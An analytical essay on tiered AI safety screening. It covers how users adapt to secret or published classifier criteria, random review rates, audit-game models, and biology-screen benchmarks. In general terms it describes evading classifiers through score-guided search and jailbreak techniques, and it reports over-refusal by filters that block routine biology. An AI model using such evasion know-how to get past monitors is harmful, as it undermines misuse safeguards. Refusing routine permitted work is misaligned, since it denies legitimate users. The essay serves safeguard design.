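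The bank in the model sets a stricter threshold because it expects all applicants to adapt, but it doesn't tell honest applicants how. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was also secret, but it had a narrow target, so the price of opacity is a weak argument against it. The argument applies better to Fable 5's visible cybersecurity screen, where a programmer with a harmless request may have to make it look very clearly safe without knowing the classifier's criteria, although the published list helps somewhat.

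### Publishing part of the rule

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, who also modelled several tests in a row, consider an operator that reveals only part of its rule. People begin with beliefs about which rule is in use. The operator can rule out some possibilities, but it must tell the truth, so it can't rule out the real one. People then make whatever change seems most worthwhile.

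In one example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. People give up 1 unit of value for each point they add to their score and gain 1 unit if they pass. If the threshold is public, the operator does best by setting it at 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then raises their score to 2 and passes. This includes the 45% of people who start between 1 and 1.9 and are not qualified, so the operator classifies only 55% of people correctly.

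Now suppose people know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Someone who starts at 1.5 stops at 1.8, because the last 0.2 points would take 0.2 units of effort and raise the chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. Someone who starts at 1.95 needs only 0.05 more points to be certain of passing, so they move up to 2. Only qualified people reach 2, and the operator makes no mistakes.

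Publishing nothing would have worked equally well in the example, because people already considered exactly these two thresholds possible. Partial disclosure would help if people also thought there was a 50% chance that nobody could pass. Reaching 2 would then raise their chance of passing by only 5 percentage points. Qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95, who make up 2.5% of everyone, would not bother, and the operator would wrongly reject them. The operator could get these cases right by telling people that it is possible to pass, without revealing the real threshold.

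The benefit depends on people thinking the rule is more lenient than it is. If they thought there was more than a 20% chance that the threshold was 2, unqualified people would aim for it too. The benefit also depends on people getting only one attempt. Someone who raised their score to 1.8 and failed would know on a second attempt that the threshold was 2. An AI provider whose users can send many requests should therefore expect less benefit from this kind of uncertainty than a bank or an employer would.

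Cohen and colleagues also show that uncertainty can make it harder to plan how to adapt. In the worst case, the number of calculations needed to find the best response grows exponentially with the number of possible rules, although it is manageable for simple linear rules with few features. This model again describes applicants seeking approval, some of them qualified, and an operator that mainly wants to judge them accurately.

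### Warning a flagged user

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models people who intend harm, such as hospital staff who look up the records of neighbours, colleagues or celebrities without a medical reason. Software flags suspicious look-ups, most of which are harmless, and the hospital has time to investigate only some of them. When the software flags a look-up, it can warn the employee that the hospital may investigate, and the employee then decides whether to go ahead.

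An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a snooper gains 1 if nobody investigates and loses 4 if somebody does. Snooping is worthwhile as long as the chance of an investigation is below 20%. If the hospital can investigate only 10% of flagged look-ups and picks them at random, every snooper goes ahead and 90% get away with it. Warning everyone would change nothing, because the chance would still be 10%. But if the hospital warns a random half and investigates only those, anyone warned faces a 20% chance of investigation, so snooping is no longer worthwhile for them. Only the unwarned half go ahead, and the share of snoopers who get away with it falls from 90% to 50% without any increase in investigations.

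Snoopers in this model know the whole policy, including the probabilities, but not which look-ups the hospital will eventually investigate. Yan and colleagues tested the method on more than 10 million record accesses, including over 26,000 alerts, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Measured by the model's own gains and losses, the hospital consistently did better with this method than with comparable methods that gave no warnings. The model counts scaring ordinary staff away from records they need as a loss.

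Hospital staff have jobs to lose, and their employer knows who they are. An AI provider's warning of possible expert review might deter a user who values their account, but it would have little effect on someone who can easily open another. The warning would also reveal to the user that the first stage had escalated the request, which an ordinary answer would not.

### Why a classifier is not like a cipher

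Cryptographers usually advise against relying on a secret design. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system, so only the key has to stay secret. Critics of secret screening criteria often appeal to this idea, and one commenter on the LessWrong essay dismissed Fable 5's hidden safeguard as security by obscurity.

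The principle works for ciphers because a key is random and easy to replace, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. With a good cipher, someone who has all but one bit right can read no more of the message than someone who guessed at random.

A classifier has nothing that works as well as a secret key. Its weights can stay private, but they come from training data, and every answer reveals a little about them. The score-guided search in the web experiment exploited what those answers revealed. A classifier also takes longer to replace than a key, as Fable 5's suspension showed.

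New weights may not remove the weakness either. Any classifier that lets ordinary requests through will make some mistakes, and people may find them without knowing anything about the weights. In the web experiment, ModernBERT missed many attacks after an alteration that the researchers chose without any feedback.

Kerckhoffs's advice still helps an operator decide which secrets to depend on. Many employees and outside testers know a screen's policy and architecture, and both are hard to change, so it is safer to assume that attackers will learn them. A threshold is easier to change. The closest thing to a cryptographic key is probably a random choice of which requests to review, because an attacker who knows the selection method still can't predict which requests will be selected.

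The case for secrecy is stronger for a newly discovered bypass, at least until the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this. It scores how easily others can obtain a technique, from lowest if the discoverer keeps it confidential to highest if it is already public.

### The legal debate

Legal scholars have discussed a similar problem in credit scoring, hiring and policing. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy much less often than companies and governments assume. Knowing a criterion helps people game it only if they can change what the algorithm measures without changing the quality that the measurement is supposed to indicate. Someone who pays off their debts to improve a credit score, for example, may also become a safer borrower. Cofone and Strandburg also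 warn that decision-makers tend to want more secrecy than is good for society, because much of the harm from secrecy falls on other people.

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky are less inclined to favour disclosure in general. They describe gaming as a series of moves in which people adapt, the operator corrects the algorithm, and people adapt again. The law can encourage or discourage these moves, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. On this view, a rule that makes decisions more accurate can still be unfair, for instance when only well-informed people know how to benefit from it.

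By Cofone and Strandburg's test, secrecy is easier to justify for AI screening than for many other uses of algorithms, because rewording a request takes little effort and may leave its harmful purpose intact. But their warning about incentives applies to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. That safeguard was a limit on frontier AI development, which also protected Anthropic from competitors, whereas a screen against biological weapons mainly protects the public. The LessWrong essay raises the concern that a hidden safeguard could expand without outsiders noticing. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomes the quick reversal but says it does not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken.

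### A public threshold for cash

US law has long combined a public threshold with measures against people who try to stay below it. Under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. The obvious way to avoid a report is to split a large deposit into smaller ones. In 1986, Congress made this a crime, called structuring, even when the money comes from a legal source.

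Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including deposits that seem designed to avoid the $10,000 threshold. They may not tell the customer about these reports. A customer knows when a large deposit triggers the routine report, but cannot be sure what a bank will find suspicious. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity of all kinds.

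A bank that files one of these secret reports normally still carries out the transaction as requested, whereas Fable 5, under its hidden safeguard, would have given a worse answer without telling the user. An AI provider could copy the banks by answering normally and reviewing the exchange later. That would not mislead the user, but it would not stop a harmful answer.

Banning adaptation can hurt people who have done nothing else wrong. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authorities had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten.

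An AI provider would find such a ban harder to enforce than a bank does. The bank and its customer both know the exact amount of a deposit, and the bank has checked who the customer is. A provider that bans trial requests has to tell them apart from second attempts by honest users whose questions it wrongly blocked.

### What an operator can publish

A reasonable approach is to publish the screen's purposes, the categories of misuse and a way to appeal, but keep private anything that shows how close a request is to being flagged, such as scores and thresholds.

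The web experiment supports keeping scores private, because Jev withstood almost every alteration tried without feedback but did much worse against the search that could see its scores. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of hiding scores, because the search also made many more attempts. The experiment did not include a search that could see only whether Jev had escalated each request, which is closer to what a chatbot user sees.

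For an AI provider, keeping the scores secret matters more than keeping the threshold secret. Someone who can see the scores doesn't need to know the threshold, because they can aim for the lowest score possible. Knowing that the threshold is 50 helps little without the scores. The cash rules are vulnerable because customers know both the threshold and the amount they are depositing.

Publishing categories seems to carry little risk, because they describe what a request is for rather than how the classifier recognises it. There appears to be no before-and-after comparison showing whether Anthropic's list made evasion easier. Publishing the complete policy text is riskier, especially if the second stage is a reasoning model that applies it directly. The AI Security Institute's tests of ChatGPT agent do not show how much riskier, because the institute had access to the monitor's reasoning as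 well as the policy text.

An appeal also gives a person some information, but it can be slow and exposes the request to closer review. Someone who made a harmless request has little reason to mind, while an attacker may not want to draw attention to the account. How much an appeal reveals depends mainly on how the decision is explained. Anthropic's API gives the category of a refused request, so a developer can learn what kind of safeguard responded but not which words triggered it or how close the decision was.

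When screening outcomes are visible, honest users can report mistakes and choose another tool, but attackers can also see whether their last attempt worked. Anthropic has made outcomes visible in all of Fable 5's fallback categories and expects more false positives as a result.

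## How much does random review restore?

An operator can send a random share of cleared requests to the second stage, whatever they contain. If the random review rate is *s*, the first stage escalates a share *q* of harmful requests and random review picks up a share *s* of the rest. Overall detection becomes

*D* = [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*] × *r*

Suppose adaptation has cut *q* to 30% and *r* is 90%. Detection is 27% without random review and 27.6% with a random review rate of 1%. If everybody learns to write requests that the first stage always clears, *q* is zero and detection falls to *s* × *r*, or 0.9%.

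Detection cannot fall below that floor as long as *r* does not fall, even if the operator announces the review rate. People can use trial requests to learn what the first stage looks for, because similar requests tend to get similar verdicts. The random draw happens after a request arrives and does not depend on its content, so a thousand trials could show at most that about one cleared request in a hundred goes to review, which the operator has already announced. The draw must be unpredictable, though, because people could learn a fixed schedule.

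*r* may be lower for requests written to look harmless, however. If it were 50%, the floor would be 0.5%.

### One request or a hundred

The chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful requests that the first stage clears is

1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)ⁿ

The table uses an *r* of 90% and the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, of which the first stage escalates 5.5%.

| Random review rate | Chance of catching a single request | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | Extra reviews per day |
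|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | 9,450 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 60% | 94,500 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 99% | 472,500 |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | 945,000 |

Random review of 1% of cleared traffic is a real threat to somebody who sends a hundred harmful requests from one account. It does very little against a person who needs only one answer, because a single request gets through 99.1% of the time. To catch half of such requests, the operator would have to review 56% of cleared traffic.

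The figures for 10 and 100 requests assume that the second stage judges each request independently. Requests from one campaign often resemble each other, so a second stage that misses one may miss them all. If it recognised every request it reviewed from 90% of campaigns and none from the other 10%, the chance of catching a campaign of 100 requests would fall only from 60% to 57%. However long the campaign, though, the chance of catching it could never exceed 90%.

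The 94,500 extra reviews add 17% to the second stage's work and catch few harmful requests. If 100 of the day's 10 million requests are harmful and the first stage clears 70 of them, random review catches 0.63 a day, or one for every 150,000 reviews. Escalation catches about one for every 20,000 reviews, even after adaptation has reduced *q* to 30%. But random review finds requests that the first stage misses, and one catch can lead the operator to the rest of an account's history.

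### Announcing the audit in advance

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other side sees it before acting. Here, an auditor announces the probability that each kind of conduct will lead to an inspection. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not whether a particular attack will be inspected, and chooses the most profitable attack or none at all.

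*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) lets the auditor also choose how severely to punish anyone it catches. Punishment discourages attackers but also harms the organisation, for example by creating a fearful workplace or requiring spare staff to replace people it suspends.

A simplified version of their model shows how much a 1% review rate asks of the punishment. Let *g* be what an attacker gains from one successful request and *L* what they lose if the second stage catches them. The attack is not worthwhile if

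*s* × *r* × *L* ≥ (1 − *s* × *r*) × *g*

When *s* × *r* is 0.9%, the loss has to be about 110 times the gain. An employer might be able to threaten a loss that large, but an AI provider that can only close an account probably can't.

Harsher punishment would close the gap, but it would also fall on people the second stage flags by mistake. Anthropic's system refused about 0.9% of the exchanges it escalated. If the second stage flagged randomly reviewed exchanges at the same rate, the example would have about 860 flags a day, fewer than one of them correct. The actual number of flags should be lower, because cleared requests look safer than escalated ones. Even so, an operator could hardly ban accounts based on these flags without a further check.

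### Random choice among flagged requests

Researchers have tested random audits mostly on a related problem, in which a system produces more alerts than its owner can investigate. A tiered screen has this problem when its second stage receives more than it can examine, for instance because somebody has flooded it.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied alert screening at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and software raised more than 30,000 alerts. If the privacy office always investigates the most serious kinds of alert first, employees who know the order can limit themselves to actions that trigger only the kinds it never reaches.

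In one model, the auditor limits the time spent on each type of alert, then randomly picks the order in which to investigate the types. In a small artificial test with four types and about 19 alerts on average, the auditor could investigate six. Under the best policy, the auditor investigated at most two alerts of each type and picked one of four orders, with probabilities of 27%, 23%, 33% and 16%. Attackers knew all of this except which order the auditor would pick.

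In the test on hospital data, Yan and colleagues used seven alert types, such as when an employee and a patient share a last name or live within half a mile of each other. They assumed that all 50 employees in the sample were willing to snoop. Once the auditor could investigate 90 alerts, a little over a fifth of the average total of about 420, snooping was not worthwhile for any of the 50. Investigating the same number of alerts in a fixed order of seriousness tended to do very poorly. A test with 1,000 credit applications gave similar results.

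The researchers chose the gains and penalties themselves and call them ad hoc, so the one-fifth figure is weak evidence of how many investigations a real hospital would need. That figure is more than 20 times the 1% rate in the example above. The researchers also assumed that each attacker makes a single attempt, that attackers are fully rational, and that the auditor's losses exactly equal the attackers' gains.

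In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the attacker makes only one attempt. Their attacker acts over many periods and sees every open alert, every past investigation and the defender's policy, but not the next random draw. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the defender against attackers that learned to exploit each of its policies.

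On recorded network traffic, this defender did 50% better than one that divided its effort evenly among alert types. Dividing effort evenly did much better than using the fixed priorities built into Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. On credit card fraud, the trained policy was typically at least 25% better than the alternatives. It did less well against a cruder attacker who went for the most valuable targets, and in one setting an older method beat it by 8%.

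In part of the network test, the defender could investigate only 1,000 alerts per half hour, while ordinary traffic alone raised about 92,000. Investigating so few can still be useful because one attack often sets off many alerts, and investigating any of them is enough to stop it. A brute-force password attack raised 1,230 alerts, so randomly checking 1% of alerts would almost certainly find it. An attack on a web application raised six, so the same check would find it about 6% of the time. These attacks resemble the long and short campaigns in the table above.

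Neither study helps with requests that the first stage clears. Tong and colleagues began with eight kinds of network attack and left one out because it raised no alerts. No way of prioritising alerts could have found that attack, and only a review of traffic without alerts might have.

### Keeping to a random policy

Audit theory assumes that the operator does what it announced. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show why doing so can be difficult. In their simplest example, half of the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and raising the score from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5.

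If the operator accepts only applicants with a 2, all the unqualified ones raise their scores. The operator then accepts everyone and is right half the time, and no other fixed rule does better. Now suppose it also accepts a random half of the applicants with a 1. Raising the score would improve an unqualified applicant's chances from 50% to 100%, but that gain is exactly offset by the effort required, so none of them do it. The operator is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, an accuracy of 75%.

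But once nobody changes their score, the score shows exactly who is qualified, and the operator could be right every time by rejecting everyone with a 1. If applicants expect this, they raise their scores after all and accuracy goes back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the operator can do even better by abandoning it after people have responded.

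The same thing could happen to a first stage. In the earlier example with five harmful requests, a cleared request was worth 2 to the sender, each point taken off the suspicion score reduced the sender's payoff by 0.05, and four of the five senders got below a known threshold of 50. Suppose the operator instead escalates every request that scores 50 or more and none that scores below 10, with the chance of escalation rising by 2.5 percentage points for each point in between. Taking a point off the score then raises a sender's chance of being cleared by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05. This gain is no larger than the 0.05 reduction, so none of the five gains by adapting and *q* is 100%.

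A fixed threshold of 10 would do the same, but the sloping rule escalates only half as many of the harmless requests that score between 10 and 50, if their scores are evenly spread. But as long as the rule works, reviewing requests in that range finds nothing harmful. An operator trying to save computing power might therefore stop reviewing them, which would return the threshold to 50.

A flat 1% rate does much less to discourage adaptation. If *r* is 90%, a harmful request that the first stage escalates gets through 10% of the time. One that the first stage clears gets through 100% of the time without random review and 99.1% of the time with it. Leaving punishment aside, avoiding escalation therefore benefits the sender almost as much as it would without random review.

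Noise in the scores can solve the commitment problem because the operator cannot undo it. In the example with two scores, suppose that qualified applicants always show a 2, while unqualified ones show a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. The operator accepts everyone who shows a 2. As before, raising the underlying score would improve an unqualified applicant's chances by only 50 percentage points, so nobody does it. Accuracy is 75%. This time the operator has no reason to change its rule, since everyone showing a 1 is unqualified and two thirds of those showing a 2 are qualified.

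Braverman and Garg therefore suggest limiting the information that decision-makers receive, which is easier to stick to than a promise to ignore some of it. But in their model, each applicant has a single score and gets only one draw. A user who can resend a request to an AI system gets a new draw each time, at the risk that the second stage catches one of the copies. A simpler way to commit to random review would be to publish the review rate and let an outside auditor confirm it.

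### Should riskier accounts face more reviews?

A provider could randomly review some accounts more often than others based on their history, but it would have to decide how much more often.

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) considered airport screeners who know exactly how likely each person is to be a terrorist. He showed that screening people in proportion to their risk finds the terrorist no faster than picking people completely at random. The method "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" who happen to have a high estimated risk (Press, quoted in Schneier 2009, *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*).

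The best method is to screen people in proportion to the square root of their risk. For example, people who are 16 times as likely to be terrorists should face extra screening four times as often (university press release, *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings*, 2009).

The reason lies in how long the search takes. If person *j* is the attacker with probability *p*ⱼ and each screening picks that person with probability *w*ⱼ, the search takes on average

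Σ *p*ⱼ / *w*ⱼ

screenings, assuming that a screening always recognises the attacker and that screeners keep no record of whom they have already checked. Setting *w*ⱼ equal to *p*ⱼ makes every term 1, so the total is the number of people, exactly as with uniform selection. The sum is smallest when *w*ⱼ is proportional to √*p*ⱼ.

Press's rule treats each person's risk as fixed, so it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the screening. To show how much this matters with an invented example, let 100 of 1,000 people each be 16 times as likely as any of the other 900 to be the attacker.

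| How screeners pick people | Average screenings if the risk estimates are right | If the attacker always comes from the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 676 | 1,300 |

The square-root rule shortens the search by about a third when the risk estimates are right and lengthens it by 30% when attackers have learned to look low-risk. Proportional screening is never better than uniform selection here and can be far worse. An AI provider that doubts its estimates could therefore reasonably stay close to a uniform rate. It can also reduce the waste that Press describes by keeping a record of the exchanges it has reviewed. However, one harmless exchange does not prove that an account will stay harmless.

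### Reviewer capacity, privacy and fairness

Human reviewers could not handle a 1% rate at this scale. At one minute per exchange, 94,500 reviews would take about 1,575 hours a day, or a full working day for nearly 200 people. Ten reviewers could read 4,800 exchanges a day, about 0.05% of the total, and would catch a run of 100 harmful requests less than 5% of the time. Specialist knowledge also limits review. In the model of Blocki and colleagues, some auditors can inspect only certain targets, and hiring more auditors who cannot inspect a target does not help cover it. If only two of a provider's reviewers understand virology, the provider can randomly review only as many virology exchanges as those two can read.

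Using a model for the second stage avoids most of this problem and also weakens the privacy objection. Random review deliberately selects exchanges that gave no sign of misuse. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends ten ordinary requests a day would have about 35 of them reviewed in a year. Many people would object if an employee read those conversations, which might concern their health or their work. They have less reason to object to a second automated check if people see only what it flags, since the first stage already reads everything. But under that restriction, people will not find the harmful requests that both stages miss.

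A uniform rate spreads reviews evenly over requests, but a second stage that is less accurate in some languages will still treat their speakers worse. Random selection also means that two people can send the same words and only one gets a refusal. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may forbid random decisions where applicants with identical features must get identical outcomes. Random review is easier to defend than a random refusal, because the second stage still judges the content.

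Fixed rules can also be unfair. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally qualified groups, one of which can change its scores with less effort. The single threshold that is most accurate overall leads to more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group finds it easier or harder to change its scores. With enough noise in the scores, nobody in either group finds changing them worthwhile, and the operator is equally accurate for both. In some cases, the noise also improves overall accuracy.

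### Sending everything to the strong check

When *s* is 100%, *D* equals *r* regardless of *q*, because the strong check is applied to every request and screening is no longer tiered. With a *q* of 30% and an *r* of 90%, detection rises from 27% to 90%, but the strong check does about 18 times as much work.

Two developers at the chip company Exstill claimed in November 2026 that faster hardware could remove this obstacle. Their paper, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), describes chips built around a single model architecture. They estimate that a safety model with 4 billion parameters could write its verdict on one of these chips in about a millisecond, compared with 39 milliseconds on Nvidia's B300. An operator could then check every prompt, and every part of every answer as the answering model writes it.

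The chips do not exist yet, and their estimated speeds come from circuit simulations. The estimates cover only the time to write a verdict of about 14 tokens and leave out the time to read the exchange. The developers concede that better-tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the advantage.

Speed may not be the main obstacle for models this small. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured a B300 running a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the same size as their smaller safety model. Serving twelve conversations at once, it produced enough text for about 260 verdicts a second, while 10 million requests a day average 116 a second. Reading the exchanges and checking long answers several times would require more hardware, but a large provider could probably still afford to run a model of this size on every exchange today.

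Accuracy is the harder problem. The larger safety model came within a point of the best open one on a standard score that combines missed harm and false alarms, but it wrongly flagged 7 to 10% of prompts in two test sets of harmless prompts designed to sound harmful. The developers report no test against people who adapt to the model. They accept that an operator may still want to send hard cases to a larger model. The tiers would then remain, with a stronger first stage and a higher *q*.

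Removing the first stage can even reduce accuracy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a Google DeepMind system in which a probe passes about 8% of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two together did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Reading everything would not end adaptation either, because people would adapt to the strong check. In Anthropic's bounty programme, testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the single strong classifier, which read every exchange in full.

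## Which criteria still work after they are known?

A known criterion keeps working if people cannot evade it without giving up part of the harm they intended. For example, a spammer can get past a filter for malware links by removing the link, but the message is then useless to the spammer. Criteria based on surface features such as vocabulary and format are easier to evade, since people can usually change those features and still get the same answer. Criteria based on the information in a harmful answer hold up better, because that information is much harder to do without.

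Let *v* be the value of a full answer to the person asking, *k* the share of that value left once they have changed the request enough to pass, and *c* the effort of changing it. Let *w* be what they could get from another source that has no screen. Changing the request is worthwhile only if

*k* × *v* − *c* > *w*

Suppose a full answer is worth 100 to someone, the effort of changing the request to pass the screen subtracts 5, and a weaker model without a screen would give an answer worth 40. If the change leaves the answer intact, the person gets a net value of 95. If it halves the answer's value, they get 45, only slightly more than from the weaker model. If it leaves only 30% of the value, they get 25 and would do better with the weaker model, even if they know exactly what the screen looks for.

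Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks makes a similar comparison, scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools available at the time. A technique that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The score also falls if only some of the model's answers work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which ones do.

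As a screening criterion, topic falls between surface features and content. Anyone can guess that the first stage of OpenAI's system checks for biology, and someone might manage to disguise a biology question. But a useful answer will normally still be about biology, and the system checks answers too. The weakness of screening by topic is that most people who ask about a flagged topic mean no harm.

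### What evasion does to the answers

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two techniques for getting past Anthropic's older classifiers reduced the quality of the model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with the first technique and 49% with the second.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first technique removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. The difference between the two matters more than their average because an attacker who knows both will use the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could probably find other techniques that reduce the score less.

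Even a moderate loss of accuracy can ruin a long project. Somebody who needed five correct answers and had no way to check them would succeed 22% of the time at the model's normal accuracy, 2.8% with the second technique and 0.4% with the first. A person who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again would be affected much less. The test is also weak evidence of how much worse answers on weapons would get, because answering multiple-choice science questions is a different task from writing instructions.

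### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's older system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the request. An answer that looks harmless by itself can still be clear to the sender, who knows what they asked. A classifier that reads the whole exchange has the same context, so to get past it, the sender needs an answer that they can interpret and the classifier cannot.

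When Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found in the bounty programme fell by more than half, but this is based on 13 discoveries under the old system and two under the new one. If the two systems had been equally strong, a gap at least this large in the new one's favour would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. The later screens also read whole exchanges, and including them makes the comparison more convincing, although they also used newer models.

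The comparison has other weaknesses. The new classifier used a larger model to check answers, so some of the improvement may come from the model's size. It also protected a different version of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

The new classifier achieved this while refusing about half as much production traffic as the old system. Anthropic used the classifier it had already built for requests and gave it the answers as well, without training it specially for whole exchanges.

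### Biology screens and familiar words

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests how AI systems respond to biology requests whose wording is a poor guide to their danger. It contains 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published studies, and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them work as agents, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, and most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had started reasoning about the task.

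LatchBio, the biology software company that produced the benchmark, says the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A filter that reacted mainly to alarming words would produce this pattern, because routine requests about a dangerous virus mention it by name, while a well-disguised hazardous request does not.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which part of a commercial system refused a request. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* therefore tested six openly available safety classifiers on their own, using 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. The table shows four of the classifiers.

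| Classifier | Concealed hazards caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | more than half |

Three of these four refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, so they did worse than a system that refused the same number at random. At least four of the six classifiers refused a toolkit for working with *Salmonella*, a genetic method of controlling malaria, and a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons such as anthrax to legitimate research 34 times and to the hazards three times. When it caught a hazard, it usually did so under a category meant for the abuse of computer code.

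These are small tests from one company, which deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often such classifiers make mistakes on ordinary traffic. But people trying to get past a screen also choose requests that look harmless, so the share of concealed hazards caught is a reasonable indication of how a classifier would do against people who adapt. The refusals of routine tasks are harder to interpret, because a provider may block dual-use biology on purpose.

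Other tests give a better impression of the leading models. Marshall and colleagues (2026) built BioTIER, a benchmark that sorts biological questions by how dangerous the information is. They describe some models that freely gave high-risk information and others that refused harmless science. However, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. The more cautious models mostly refused questions closely related to dangerous knowledge.

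*ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task worded to hide its harmful purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still refused it every time. These models did not refuse all laboratory work, since only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts at another task, programming a laboratory robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused very little. These results suggest that some systems can recognise a harmful purpose from the content of a request, but the evidence comes from a single disguised task.

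Recognising content seems to take more computation than recognising words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports that models with room to reason could potentially identify more of the real threats. In LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote a median of 343 words of reasoning when it caught a hazard and 141 when it missed one. This does not prove that longer reasoning caused the better verdicts, and on routine tasks the wrong verdicts had the longer reasoning.

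A first stage that uses little compute is therefore the part of the screen most likely to rely on surface features. Such results also go out of date quickly. A newer version of xAI's Grok 4.6 has since done better on the benchmark than any other model LatchBio had tested.

### The safety margin

A wide safety margin can also make evasion less harmful. Suppose every request has a suspicion score from 0 to 100, real harm begins at 50, and someone finds a way to lower any request's score by 30 points.

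| Blocking starts at | What gets through with a 30-point reduction | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Requests that originally scored 50 to 80 | Harmful requests |
| 10 | Requests that originally scored 10 to 40 | Harmless requests inside the margin |

The same technique gets past both screens, but with the lower threshold it unlocks only requests that the provider blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and says the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 up to the end of June were of this kind. A technique that lowered scores by 50 points would also let through harmful requests that originally scored between 50 and 60. Anthropic would call it a narrow harmful jailbreak if it unlocked only one kind of harmful behaviour.

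The margin doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it still has to make a harmful request look clearly safe, which is usually harder than making it look slightly less suspicious. But even a wide margin does little against a surface trick that lowers any request's score to almost nothing.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, which meant that harmless questions were blocked too. The company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the effect on outside tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

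Screening is difficult partly because good and bad purposes can require the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Someone with a harmful purpose can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic says it started with a very broad classifier because the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

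On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 should now answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

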